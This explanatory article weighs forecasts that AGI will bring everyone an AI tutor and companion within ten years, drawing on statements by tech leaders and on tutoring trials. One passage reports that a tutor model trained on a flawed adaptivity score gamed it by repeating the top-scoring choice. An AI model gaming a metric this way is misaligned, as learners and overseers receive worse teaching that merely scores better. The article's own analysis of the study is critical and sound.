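# Will AGI bring everyone a personal AI tutor and companion within ten years? The claims, the forecasts and the evidence

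## What is being predicted, and what do the words mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. There is no agreed test for it, and companies, researchers and forecasters each use their own definition. An AI tutor is a system that teaches one learner through dialogue, feedback and practice exercises it selects. An AI companion is a conversational system that people use for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Both kinds of product are already on sale. A popular expectation is that AGI will arrive within about ten years and that everyone will then have a personal tutor and companion.

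The expectation owes much to a handful of technology leaders, whose own statements are narrower than the version in circulation.

### Who predicted what

One of the best-known predictions about AI tutors comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. His essay *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), published on 23 September 2024, describes what people will be able to do "in the next couple of decades". He expects children to learn from "virtual tutors" that adapt to each of them, cover every subject and language, and go at a speed that suits the child. The passage on tutors, reproduced in the blog post *Sam Altman’s The Intelligence Age* (2024), gives no date. The essay does give a timeframe for superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) reports that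 Altman thought it possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days after the essay's publication is March 2030, and five thousand days after is June 2038.

Altman's later statements about AI have grown bolder. In late 2025 he said he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that do things people cannot (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). On a podcast of 6 December 2026 he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. He also said it was hard to have strong intuitions about what future models will do or how quickly (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He has been more patient about education, where he expected major change over the next 18 years, to 2043 (Fortune, 2025).

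Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, predicted on *The Tonight Show* in February 2025 that great medical advice and great tutoring would become "free, commonplace" over the next ten years, according to The Nightly's *Bill Gates*. This forecast is about the price of expertise, not AGI. In the transcript in Grabien's *Bill Gates*, he argues that great doctors and great teachers are rare, that there are too few mental health professionals, and that AI will make intelligence almost free, as the microchip did with computing. In 2023 he had set a much shorter deadline for AI tutors. In an interview with AARP, an American organisation for older people, he conceded that AI was "still not totally reliable".

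The companion half of the claim appears in a June 2023 prediction by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said children would have AI tutors with "the machine version of infinite love". One system would be both tutor and companion. Prakash (2023) put the phrase in the headline of *Marc Andreessen predicts that children will have their own A.I.-powered tutors*. In his book *Brave New Words*, Sal Khan, founder of the online-lesson charity Khan Academy, likens the AI tutor to Aristotle teaching Alexander the Great. The hosts of Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn’t* podcast explain that Aristotle could slow down where Alexander struggled and go faster or deeper where he did not.

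For AGI itself, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is a useful source because he has forecast its arrival often and has said what he means by the term. He once gave Axios a range of five to ten years, with a high bar for what would count, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. Later, in a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said he expected AGI in about 2030, "plus or minus a year". In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it was two to three years off, which 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) interpreted as 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, cautions that news outlets disagree about the figures Hassabis gave earlier in the year, so it is uncertain exactly how his forecast changed,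 though the date has clearly moved closer.

The popular claim combines parts of three forecasts. Altman predicts AI tutors but gives no date. Gates does give a date for tutors, though his forecast doesn't involve AGI. Hassabis forecasts when AGI will arrive and doesn't include tutors.

### Four links

For the claim to come true as people usually tell it, four things must hold:

1. AGI arrives by the date.
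2. AGI makes a good tutor or companion possible.
3. People get it and use it.
4. It does them good.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. AGI may come late because the engineering proves hard or governments slow the work down. Altman himself now leans towards limits. According to Sanders, he said in the December podcast that governments would need to cap how far models surpass people. He also said he was "not super-high" in confidence that nothing would go wrong under full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help.

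AGI may also arrive but teach badly. A system could outperform people at accounting, law and programming and still fail to keep a bored nine-year-old's attention, since the child has to do the learning and may not want to. An AI companion could be excellent at conversation but little help to someone who needs a friend to drive them to hospital.

People also have to adopt the technology. *Sam Altman最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), which presents an interview of 23 August 2026 in Chinese, shows that Altman has changed his mind about how quickly they will. When OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, he expected a rapid shake-up of the software industry. Three years later he admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He gave himself as an example, saying that he has Codex, OpenAI's own agent, but still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps to-do lists as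 he has for twenty years. If even the head of OpenAI keeps his old habits, many people could leave a free and excellent tutor unopened on their phones. "Everyone" also includes children who have no phone, which makes the prediction harder to fulfil.

Heavy use would not show that people benefit either. A student can use a tutor every evening to get the homework finished and learn less than by struggling through it alone. Someone can talk with a companion for hours and see less of their friends. Whether people benefit depends on what happens to them afterwards, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

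A prediction that depends on four conditions can be unlikely even if each condition is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

That sum understates the prospects for tutors, because they can also be built without AGI. Khan Academy has already built one, Khanmigo, in partnership with OpenAI, as the hosts of Chicago Booth's podcast mention. Hassabis said at Stanford that he would have liked to build AGI more slowly, perhaps ten years later, and to break off specialised systems along the way so that society benefited in the meantime. His model was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which three million researchers use by the count he gave in the talk that McDowell published. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be very useful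 years before a general one exists, though it is an imperfect guide to tutoring because success is much harder to measure in teaching than in protein folding.

A little arithmetic shows how much this second route matters. Let *p* be the chance of AGI by 2036, *a* the chance of good tutors for everyone if AGI comes, and *b* the chance of them if it does not. The overall chance is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

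With invented values of 60% for *p*, 50% for *a* and 30% for *b*, the answer is 42%. Halving the chance of AGI to 30% lowers the answer only to 36%. The date of AGI matters to the tutor forecast in proportion to the gap between *a* and *b*, which is how much more AGI would improve the odds than ordinary progress in AI would. Someone who thinks that present systems are nearly good enough, and that the real obstacles are habit and motivation, should give AGI timelines little weight when forecasting tutors.

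### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), defines AGI fairly loosely as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition requires only "most", a system could qualify and still be worse than people at a large minority of jobs, possibly including teaching or caring for others.

Hassabis defines AGI strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, which Kanchwala describes. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Very few humans would pass this test. Other definitions set different standards. A World Economic Forum podcast introduces AGI as AI "smarter than humans at just about everything",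 which means surpassing humans rather than matching them.

The gap between definitions of AGI became obvious in the autumn of 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to judge whether Astra qualified and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The following month Hassabis put AGI two to three years in the future. The two men run rival laboratories and may well judge the state of the technology differently, but they could also agree on every fact about Astra and still give these two dates if they define AGI differently. Brockman conceded at the same briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras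 Tour*, concluded that it had become a marketing term.

That verdict is too harsh for a forecast that defines AGI, though about right for one that doesn't. The definition also changes the claim about tutors. If Brockman is right, the first link already holds, and the claim now depends on the other three. If Hassabis's bar is the right one, good tutors may well arrive before AGI, since a tutor doesn't need to be able to discover general relativity unaided.

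### How to read a forecast

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It should give the probability that AGI arrives by various years, such as 2030 and 2040, and the probability that it arrives much later or never. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Reports usually give only the median, which leaves out much of the forecast. Here are two invented forecasters with the same median, 2034.

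| Chance of AGI by the end of | 2030 | 2034 | 2036 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Forecaster B | 35% | 50% | 54% | 70% |

Forecaster A expects steady progress that reaches AGI in the mid-2030s. Forecaster B thinks that present methods will either reach AGI soon or stall for a long time. A journalist would report both forecasts as "AGI in 2034", even though B's probability of AGI by 2030 is more than three times A's. B also gives a 30% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2050, compared with A's 1%.

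"Within ten years", said in December 2026, means by the end of 2036, which is one column of that table. The chance by then is 80% for A and 54% for B. A forecaster whose median is 2040 might still give the claim a 40% chance. The deadline also depends on when the claim was made. Gates's ten years, counted from his broadcast, end in early 2035.

A group's median is the middle answer when its members' answers are listed in order. If five people answer 2028, 2029, 2035, 2060 and 2090, the median is 2035, though four of them gave a different year.

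Company leaders seldom give probabilities. Hassabis gave a range of "plus or minus a year", but he did not say whether he was 50% or 95% sure that AGI would arrive within it. Altman's "very surprised" suggests a high probability but not a specific one. In the Stanford talk that McDowell published, Hassabis complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their statements when there was "huge uncertainty".

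### How to read a trial

Finding out whether a tutor helps requires a different sort of evidence. Comparing students who use an AI tutor with students who do not is a poor guide, because the users may be keener, or further behind, to begin with. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people, classes or schools to a treatment at random. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment.

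Suppose 200 students take part in a trial, and 100 of them, chosen at random, get the tutor. At the end of term, everyone takes the same test. The students without the tutor average 60 points and those with it average 62. Whether two points is a lot depends on how widely scores vary, which is usually measured by the standard deviation, or SD. If the SD on this test is 10 points, roughly two thirds of students score within 10 points of the average. The gain is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2 SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. A gain of 0.1 SD would move the same student to about the 54th. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare results from different tests, although a gain on a short quiz about last week's lesson is easier to produce than the same gain on a national exam.

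Chance can still create a gap between the groups. With 100 students in each group, a trial of a tutor that had no effect would show a gap of two points or more, in either direction, about one time in six. With 1,000 in each group this would almost never happen, so positive results from small trials deserve some suspicion.

An average gain of two points among 100 students could mean that every student improved by two points, or that 40 students used the tutor and improved by five while the other 60 never opened it and didn't improve. In the second case, the tutor teaches well, and the problem is getting students to use it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by recording use as well as test scores. They can do the same for companions, replacing the test with, say, a loneliness questionnaire.

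## Does a personal tutor or companion need general AI?

Whether a tutor needs AGI depends on what the tutor has to do. Suppose a ten-year-old girl with a tutor sitting beside her writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. She has made the common mistake of adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers.

### One wrong answer

The tutor first tries to find out why the student wrote this answer. She may have slipped, or she may believe that you add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, and a false belief needs more help than a slip. So the tutor asks her for 1/2 + 1/2. If she writes 2/4, she believes the rule, and she has also claimed that two halves make one half, since 2/4 equals 1/2.

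The tutor asks her whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, rather than telling her that the answer is 5/6, which she could copy down without learning anything. It is less, which can't be right if she started with a half and added something. That feedback gives her a reason to drop the rule. For the next problem the tutor picks 1/2 + 1/4, where she has to rewrite only one of the fractions, and then returns to 1/2 + 1/3, which she can now do in sixths. Throughout, the tutor watches for boredom and frustration, and speeds up, slows down or makes a joke to keep her working.

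Present AI systems can do much of this. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, on Eedi's mathematics platform in five UK secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message before a student saw it. They approved 74.4% of the 3,617 messages unchanged and found only five factual errors. Of their edits, 44.3% (about one message in nine) adjusted the pace, usually because the model was still asking probing questions after the student had lost patience. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone or persona.

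| The tutor's job | Can a present system do it? |
|---|---|
| Find the misconception | Yes, for common errors; Eedi's platform supplied the model with the likely misconception behind each wrong answer |
| Choose the next problem | Yes, where someone has already put the exercises in a sensible order |
| Give feedback | Yes |
| Withhold the answer | Yes, if instructed to, but it is worse at judging when to stop |
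| Keep the learner at work | Only partly; this is where human tutors intervened most |

The last row may matter most. Roee Naim, who runs a tutoring marketplace, built an AI study tool that hardly anyone used and concluded that "motivation comes from people" (*We built the AI study tool every parent wants*, 2026). He has a business interest in that conclusion, but he is describing the failure of his own product.

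### Two sigma

Much of the hope for AI tutors goes back to *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), an essay by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. The essay describes experiments in which two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, taught probability or cartography to children in grades four, five and eight, in 11 lessons over three weeks. They randomly assigned some children to an ordinary class of about 30. Others were assigned to a class of the same size that used "mastery learning", in which the teacher tests the children, corrects what each one missed and tests them again. The rest had a tutor as well as the tests and corrections.

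The average tutored child scored two standard deviations, or two sigma, above the average of the ordinary class, higher than 98% of its students. Mastery learning without tutoring raised the average by about one sigma. Bloom concluded that most children could learn this well, but that one-to-one tutoring was too expensive for most societies, and he challenged researchers to find something cheaper. Sal Khan presented Khanmigo as an answer in a 2023 talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

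In Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024), the policy researcher Paul von Hippel re-examined the two dissertations and found that they were well designed and the two-sigma gap was real. But the gap was measured with a short test on an unfamiliar topic, where large gains are easiest to get. The tutored children also took extra quizzes, got corrections on what they had missed and received about an hour more teaching a week. The mastery-learning group, which also had the quizzes and corrections but no tutors, gained 1.1 sigma, leaving about 0.9 for the tutoring itself. Bloom's "tutoring" could also mean two or three students per tutor. In a 2011 review quoted by the blog Isegoria, the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn counted only one of the six experiments as one-to-one.

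Later reviews put the benefit of human tutors far lower. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled randomised studies of tutoring in 2020 and found an average gain of 0.37 SD, which von Hippel translates as 14 percentile points. None of the 96 studies they reviewed reached two sigma. An earlier review, from 1982, found an average gain of 0.33 SD. In that review, tutoring raised scores much more on narrow tests that the researchers wrote themselves (0.84 SD) than on standardised tests (0.27 SD).

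A third of a standard deviation (SD) is still a large effect in education, where most programmes achieve 0.1 SD or less. But human tutoring that achieves it is expensive. Saga Education, which gives pairs of students in Chicago a daily session with a trained tutor, raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD at $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year. The AI tutor Khanmigo cost $99 a year when von Hippel wrote. At that price, an AI tutor with half of Saga's effect would be good value, but it could not be expected to lift the average child into the top 2%.

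### The software that caught up with tutors

Computer programs had come close to human tutors years before anyone could buy a chatbot. The simplest kind, answer-based software, checks only the final answer. The girl types 2/5, and the program marks it wrong and perhaps offers a hint. Step-based software, usually called an intelligent tutoring system, has her enter every line of her working: the common denominator, each rewritten fraction, then the sum. It checks each line against programmed rules for solving the problem and gives a hint at the first wrong line. It also tracks the skills she has shown and moves her on when she has mastered them.

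VanLehn's 2011 review compared these programs with human tutors. Human tutoring raised scores by 0.79 SD over no tutoring, step-based software by 0.76 and answer-based software by 0.31, according to the summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. The human figure is about twice the 0.37 that Nickow and colleagues found, probably in large part because the tests were different. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a review of 50 controlled evaluations, found a median gain of 0.66 SD for the software, which also depended heavily on whether the test was local or standardised. The near tie between human tutors and step-based software is therefore more informative than the size of either gain.

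VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, proposed that students learn much more when a tutor checks each step of their work than when it checks only the answer, but that discussing the reasoning within each step adds little more. Researchers had expected learning to keep increasing as the exchange between tutor and student became more detailed.

His explanation is that human tutors are more ordinary than people imagine. They could do everything the imaginary tutor did with 2/5, but they seldom do. *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn's review of observational studies, reports that tutors usually know which skills a student lacks but rarely find out what false beliefs the student holds. Telling tutors about those beliefs does not usually make them teach better. They mostly choose problems from a standard sequence, from easy to hard, and move on after two or three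 correct answers. They rarely lead a student towards an absurd conclusion, as the imaginary tutor did by comparing 2/5 with a half. A typical tutor would just show the girl again how to find a common denominator, and for most students that seems to be enough.

Students make little use of a human tutor's flexibility either. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students preparing for an important course asked about 3.3 substantial questions an hour. Familiarity also seems to matter less than expected, since tutors who worked with the same student for a long time were no more effective than tutors who rotated.

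This is the best evidence that narrow systems suffice. If software that could not hold a conversation matched human tutors, good tutoring cannot require AGI. The inference holds for fractions or school physics, where a program can check the steps. It is much weaker for essay writing or history, where there is no list of acceptable next lines. The software was also compared with typical tutors, and the best tutors may achieve much more. VanLehn points out that students in laboratory studies nearly always do the work in front of them, whereas students in classrooms drift off. He regards engagement as arguably the most important factor in classroom success and thinks human tutors are especially good at sustaining it. They have little chance to show this skill in a study where the students are already paying attention.

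### How a current AI tutor works

Current AI tutors are built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can answer in ordinary language on almost any subject. This removes the biggest limitation of rule-based tutors, because developers don't have to write rules for each exercise and students can ask anything. But by default the model tends to give students the answer, so developers have to make it teach instead.

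Developers can adapt a model for tutoring by giving it instructions before the student's first message or by training it further on examples of good teaching. LearnLM had both the further training and instructions to ask Socratic questions that would help students find their own mistakes. DataCamp, which sells online courses, built its tutor around 30 core teaching behaviours, and Bronsdon (2026) reports in *This is the worst AI tutor we'll ever have* that it cost 10 to 20 times more per learning hour.

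The developer then supplies curriculum material so the model doesn't have to improvise the lesson. For each mistake on the Eedi platform, LearnLM received the full question, the student's wrong answer and notes on the misconception usually behind it. For 2/5, the note might read "adds numerators and denominators separately". Much of the apparent insight in a good reply can come from the teacher who wrote that note in advance. In 2024, von Hippel suggested a similar combination of chatbots with a textbook, a mathematics program or one of the older tutoring systems, after finding that chatbots quickly went wrong when teaching Pythagoras' theorem.

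A record of the learner gives the model information about earlier sessions. It can be as simple as the rule-based tutor's checklist, with a few notes in plain language. LearnLM had no such information in the trial, and one supervising tutor noticed that it could not greet a girl the tutor had already helped twice.

The last component is a limit on giving answers. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) warns that AI tutors can backfire when students rely on them too heavily. A developer can block the model from giving a solution until the student has tried, or limit it to one hint at a time. These rules don't determine when a struggling child should see a worked example, or stop her from opening an ordinary chatbot in another window.

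### What a companion adds

A companion can use the same kind of language model, with three additions. The first is a persona, a set of instructions that gives the model a name, a history and a manner of speaking, so that the character is recognisable from one day to the next. The second is lasting memory, which needs separate software because a language model retains nothing once a conversation ends. The software saves notes such as "sister's wedding on Saturday", finds the relevant ones when the user comes back and gives them to the model along with the new message. The third is the ability to start a conversation. On Sunday morning, for example, a timer prompts the model to generate a question about how the wedding went.

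Each of these is ordinary engineering and doesn't require AGI. They can still fail in mundane ways, as when an old note leads the companion to ask about a dog that has died. Memory probably matters more for companions than for tutors, because rotating tutors taught as well as familiar ones, but few people would want a friend who kept being replaced.

Judgement is harder to engineer. A good friend can tell when to disagree, when to say nothing and when to insist that someone see a doctor. An AI that did this as reliably as a sensible adult would need a broad understanding of people, so the case for needing something close to AGI is stronger here, though many users may not ask for that level of judgement.

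### Karpathy's Korean tutor

The best-known argument that present systems fall far short of a good tutor comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started an education company, Eureka. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about learning Korean, first by himself on the internet, then in a class of about ten, and finally with a tutor. After a very short conversation, he said, the tutor understood what he knew and what he didn't. She asked questions that revealed how he thought about the language, then gave him material that was never too hard or too easy. He felt that the only limit on his learning was himself. In his view, language models were "not even close" to doing this fully. He was waiting for that capability before trying to build such a tutor, and was building a conventional course in the meantime.

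He cares about difficulty because he thinks people give up when material is too hard or too easy. If he is right, a tutor who diagnoses a learner's level well has less need to coax them to keep going.

Karpathy's story is his impression of one tutor, and he is an unusual student who told Patel that he had loved school and stayed until his PhD. A system that suits him could still fail with a child who would rather be outside. VanLehn's evidence also suggests that tutors seldom probe a student's beliefs as deeply as Karpathy thought his did, though VanLehn notes that this describes what tutors usually do, not what they can do. VanLehn's findings do support Karpathy's view that tutors can often tell within a few minutes how much help a student needs.

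Even if Karpathy was right about the systems of 2025, it doesn't follow that a tutor needs AGI. In the same interview, he called the problem "tractable and buildable" and expected AI to take over the work in stages, beginning with the teaching assistants who answer basic questions. The claim that understanding a learner requires most of the abilities that define AGI goes further than he did. Its supporters can argue that a learner's mind is harder to model than fractions are, and that a tutor for every subject must know every subject. But language models already cover a wide range of subjects, and the old software matched typical human tutors in mathematics and physics with only a checklist of skills.

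A better argument for Karpathy's caution is that good teaching is hard to measure, and so hard to train for. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) built a score, from −1 to +1, for how well an AI tutor adapts its lessons to the learner. They had an AI tutor plan five activities for each of 2,000 imaginary learners, then trained a second model to do better on the cases with the lowest-scoring plans. The average score rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but 31 trained educators, who didn't know which model had written which plans, gave the second model's plans an average rating of 3.03, compared with 4.46 for the first's.

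The score was flawed because it rated each choice separately, as if the learner never changed, and then averaged the ratings. Suppose that for a beginner close guidance scores 1.0, lighter support 0.6 and independent work 0.2. A sensible plan would withdraw help as the child improved, with two closely guided activities, two with lighter support and one done alone. That plan averages (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2) ÷ 5 = 0.68, while a plan with five closely guided activities averages 1.0. The trained model likewise repeated the highest-scoring choice every time.

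The experiment involved no real students, and it shows only that one flawed score is a bad target. The educators had also thought quite well of the plans that scored worst. Still, the experiment illustrates a general difficulty. In April, Karpathy (2026) posted *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a summary of a talk that he had an AI write. According to the summary, models improve fastest where success can be checked automatically. A computer can check a proof or run a program in moments, but whether a child has understood fractions may not be clear until next month's test.

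Karpathy has become much more optimistic about AI since the Korean story, though mainly about coding. He decided that AI coding agents had crossed a threshold in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports, from his interview on the *No Priors* podcast, that by March 2026 he had not written a line of code for months.

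Karpathy discussed teaching in the same interview, which is available as a lightly paraphrased transcript (Paradžik, *Andrej Karpathy on the future of education*, 2026). He said that he now explained things to AI agents rather than to people, because an agent could then explain them to each learner with endless patience and at the right level. He said he could write out the order in which the agent should teach a subject and leave the rest to it. "We're not fully there yet," he said. He thought he could still explain things slightly better himself, but did not expect that to last. In May he joined the AI company Anthropic to work on training its models (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026).

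His view had changed a lot in five months, but it concerned a different skill. In March he was talking about explanation, where the learner asks and the agent answers. His Korean tutor had impressed him by finding out what he didn't know before he could ask. A keen adult can make up for much of that gap by asking good questions, but the girl who wrote 2/5 doesn't know there is anything to ask.

Ordinary progress could plausibly produce good tutors for school mathematics without AGI. That makes *b*, the chance of good tutors for everyone if AGI does not come, fairly high for this subject, as long as students use the tutors. AGI would make more difference in subjects where nobody can check the steps, and perhaps with children who don't want to learn.

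## How well do AI tutors teach when students use them?

The most direct comparison between human tutors and AI tutors built on language models is *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026). The company Handshake AI ran and paid for the study, in which people received tutoring for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school.

### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

Each student took a 27-question test in mathematics or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes going over the mistakes. Students then had an hour with an AI tutor by typed chat or a human tutor by live video call, or, in the control group, watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE. The researchers assigned students to these three groups at random. Afterwards, every student took a second test with new questions. There were 13 AI tutors for each subject, and the human tutors had either written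 GRE questions professionally or taught for the exam for at least five years. Both kinds of tutor received the student's first test but not the second. The analysis covers 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, who earned $50 a session.

After adjusting for starting scores, students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than the control group, and students with a human tutor by 7.04 points more. The AI group's extra gain equals between one and a half and two more correct answers, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

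The researchers concluded that AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent. This is a stronger claim than saying they found no difference, because a small study can miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the largest gap they would accept as unimportant, here 4.09 percentage points in either direction. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the actual gap, roughly the range of values that fit the data, and declare equivalence only if the whole interval lies within that margin. The best estimate put human tutors 0.58 points ahead, and the interval ran from 2.18 points in their favour to 1.03 points in favour of AI, well within the margin.

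However, the four-point margin was generous. Four points is only about one question in 27, but human tutoring added only seven points, so an AI tutor could lose more than half of that benefit and still be within the margin. The interval is more informative than the verdict, because even at its worst end the AI tutors lost only about 30% of what human tutors added.

The result also differed by subject. In mathematics the AI tutors were 0.88 points ahead and passed the test. In verbal reasoning they were 2.19 points behind, with an interval from 4.31 to 0.07 points behind, which extended beyond that subject's margin of 3.89. Human tutors were therefore probably still better at teaching verbal reasoning, where a student's steps are harder to check, although the researchers could not show that the gap differed between the two subjects.

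The weakest part of the study is the small number of human tutors. There were nine for each subject, and they taught 140 sessions in total, compared with 2,139 for the AI tutors. Even many students taught by the same person provide little evidence about human tutoring in general. The researchers allowed for this, which left them with 1.59 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information there is for judging uncertainty. They acknowledge that this very low number makes the calculation uncertain. Equivalence between the AI and human tutors held when the researchers removed the 86 students who had taken both subjects, and when they left out each human tutor in turn. It failed in both subjects in a simpler analysis that did not adjust for starting scores.

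No group spent the hour practising GRE questions alone, so the study can't separate the tutor's effect from that of an hour's practice. Students also took the second test straight after the lesson.

The AI tutors varied widely in price and general ability, but the researchers could not detect a difference in how much their students learned. Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model, cost about 7 cents a session, and its students gained 13.1 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro cost $21.24, and its students gained 15.7. A human tutor would have cost about $75. With around 160 sessions per AI tutor, the study could have missed a real difference of two or three points. Still, this less publicised result may matter more for the argument about AGI, because if AI tutors mainly lacked intelligence, students of the most capable models should have gained clearly more.

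### A tutor with a human supervisor

Paid adults preparing for an exam are easier to teach than a class of 14-year-olds. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the first trial by Google and Eedi, which took place in ordinary UK mathematics lessons in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, Eedi's platform offered help and then set the same question again. Some pupils received a hint written in advance for that mistake. The others had a typed chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor, and the platform picked one of these at random for each session.

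| Share of pupils who… | Fixed hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrected their answer at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| got at least one later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning, because pupils faced a new problem on a new topic without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The estimated chance that LearnLM was better than human tutors was 93.6%, and it was almost certainly better than fixed hints.

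The 66% figure measures what LearnLM and an experienced tutor achieved together, and the trial had no group that used LearnLM alone. The supervising tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with little or no change, and many of their edits were for pupils who were losing patience with its questions. Without those edits, some of these pupils would probably have given up, and the figure might have been lower.

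The LearnLM trial is good evidence for a cheaper kind of human tutoring. When asked about LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of the tutors chose being able to support several pupils at once. The trial did not test whether a school could do without the tutors.

### Whole classes in Sierra Leone

In a later trial in Sierra Leone, Google removed the message-by-message checks but kept the teacher in the room. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes the trial, which tested Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot meant to lead students to an answer with questions. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons.

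In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic and gave students a starting prompt. Students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, one typing while the other took notes. The teacher then led a class discussion and summed up. Guiding questions appeared in 76.4% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2.1%.

An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests. Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 standard deviations, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

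Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind described the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). That conversion makes a moderate gain sound bigger than it is, because it assumes that students in low- and middle-income countries usually improve by only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year.

Stronger students benefited more. For every standard deviation (SD) a student started above average, the gain was 0.195 SD larger. This implies that a student who began one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who began one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Google's researchers suspect that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker students back. A tutor that communicates in writing is of limited use to a child who reads poorly.

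The trial tested a package that included Gemini, paired work, new devices and a redesigned lesson. Teachers in both groups had received the same training, so the training doesn't explain the gain. But some of the gain could have come from working in pairs or from the excitement of using a tablet, and no group had those things without the AI. The teachers also did much of the tutor's job by choosing the topic, writing the opening prompts and keeping pairs on task.

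### Tools that lecturers built themselves

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, gave teachers even more control. They helped lecturers design the AI tools that the lecturers thought their students needed, instead of supplying a tutor. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and involved 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly on applied subjects such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis.

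Only some of the tools were tutors. In 18 classes, lecturers built tutors for practice, exam preparation and feedback, and in 19 they built coaching agents that questioned students about their reasoning. The most common tool, in 25 classes, helped students find course materials and keep track of practical matters. Others simulated a business or played a client whom students had to interview. A typical class had tools for three purposes.

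The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the AI tools straight away and which would wait a term. They then compared each class with its own past results. If the average score rose from 70 to 75 in a class with AI and from 70 to 72 in a class without it, the estimated effect of AI would be the extra three points. The two-point rise they share may have another cause, such as a good year.

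Under this method, the tools raised exam scores by an estimated 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Students took the exams in person, under supervision and without AI. This matters because in many studies it is hard to tell whether students learned more or just got better answers from the AI.

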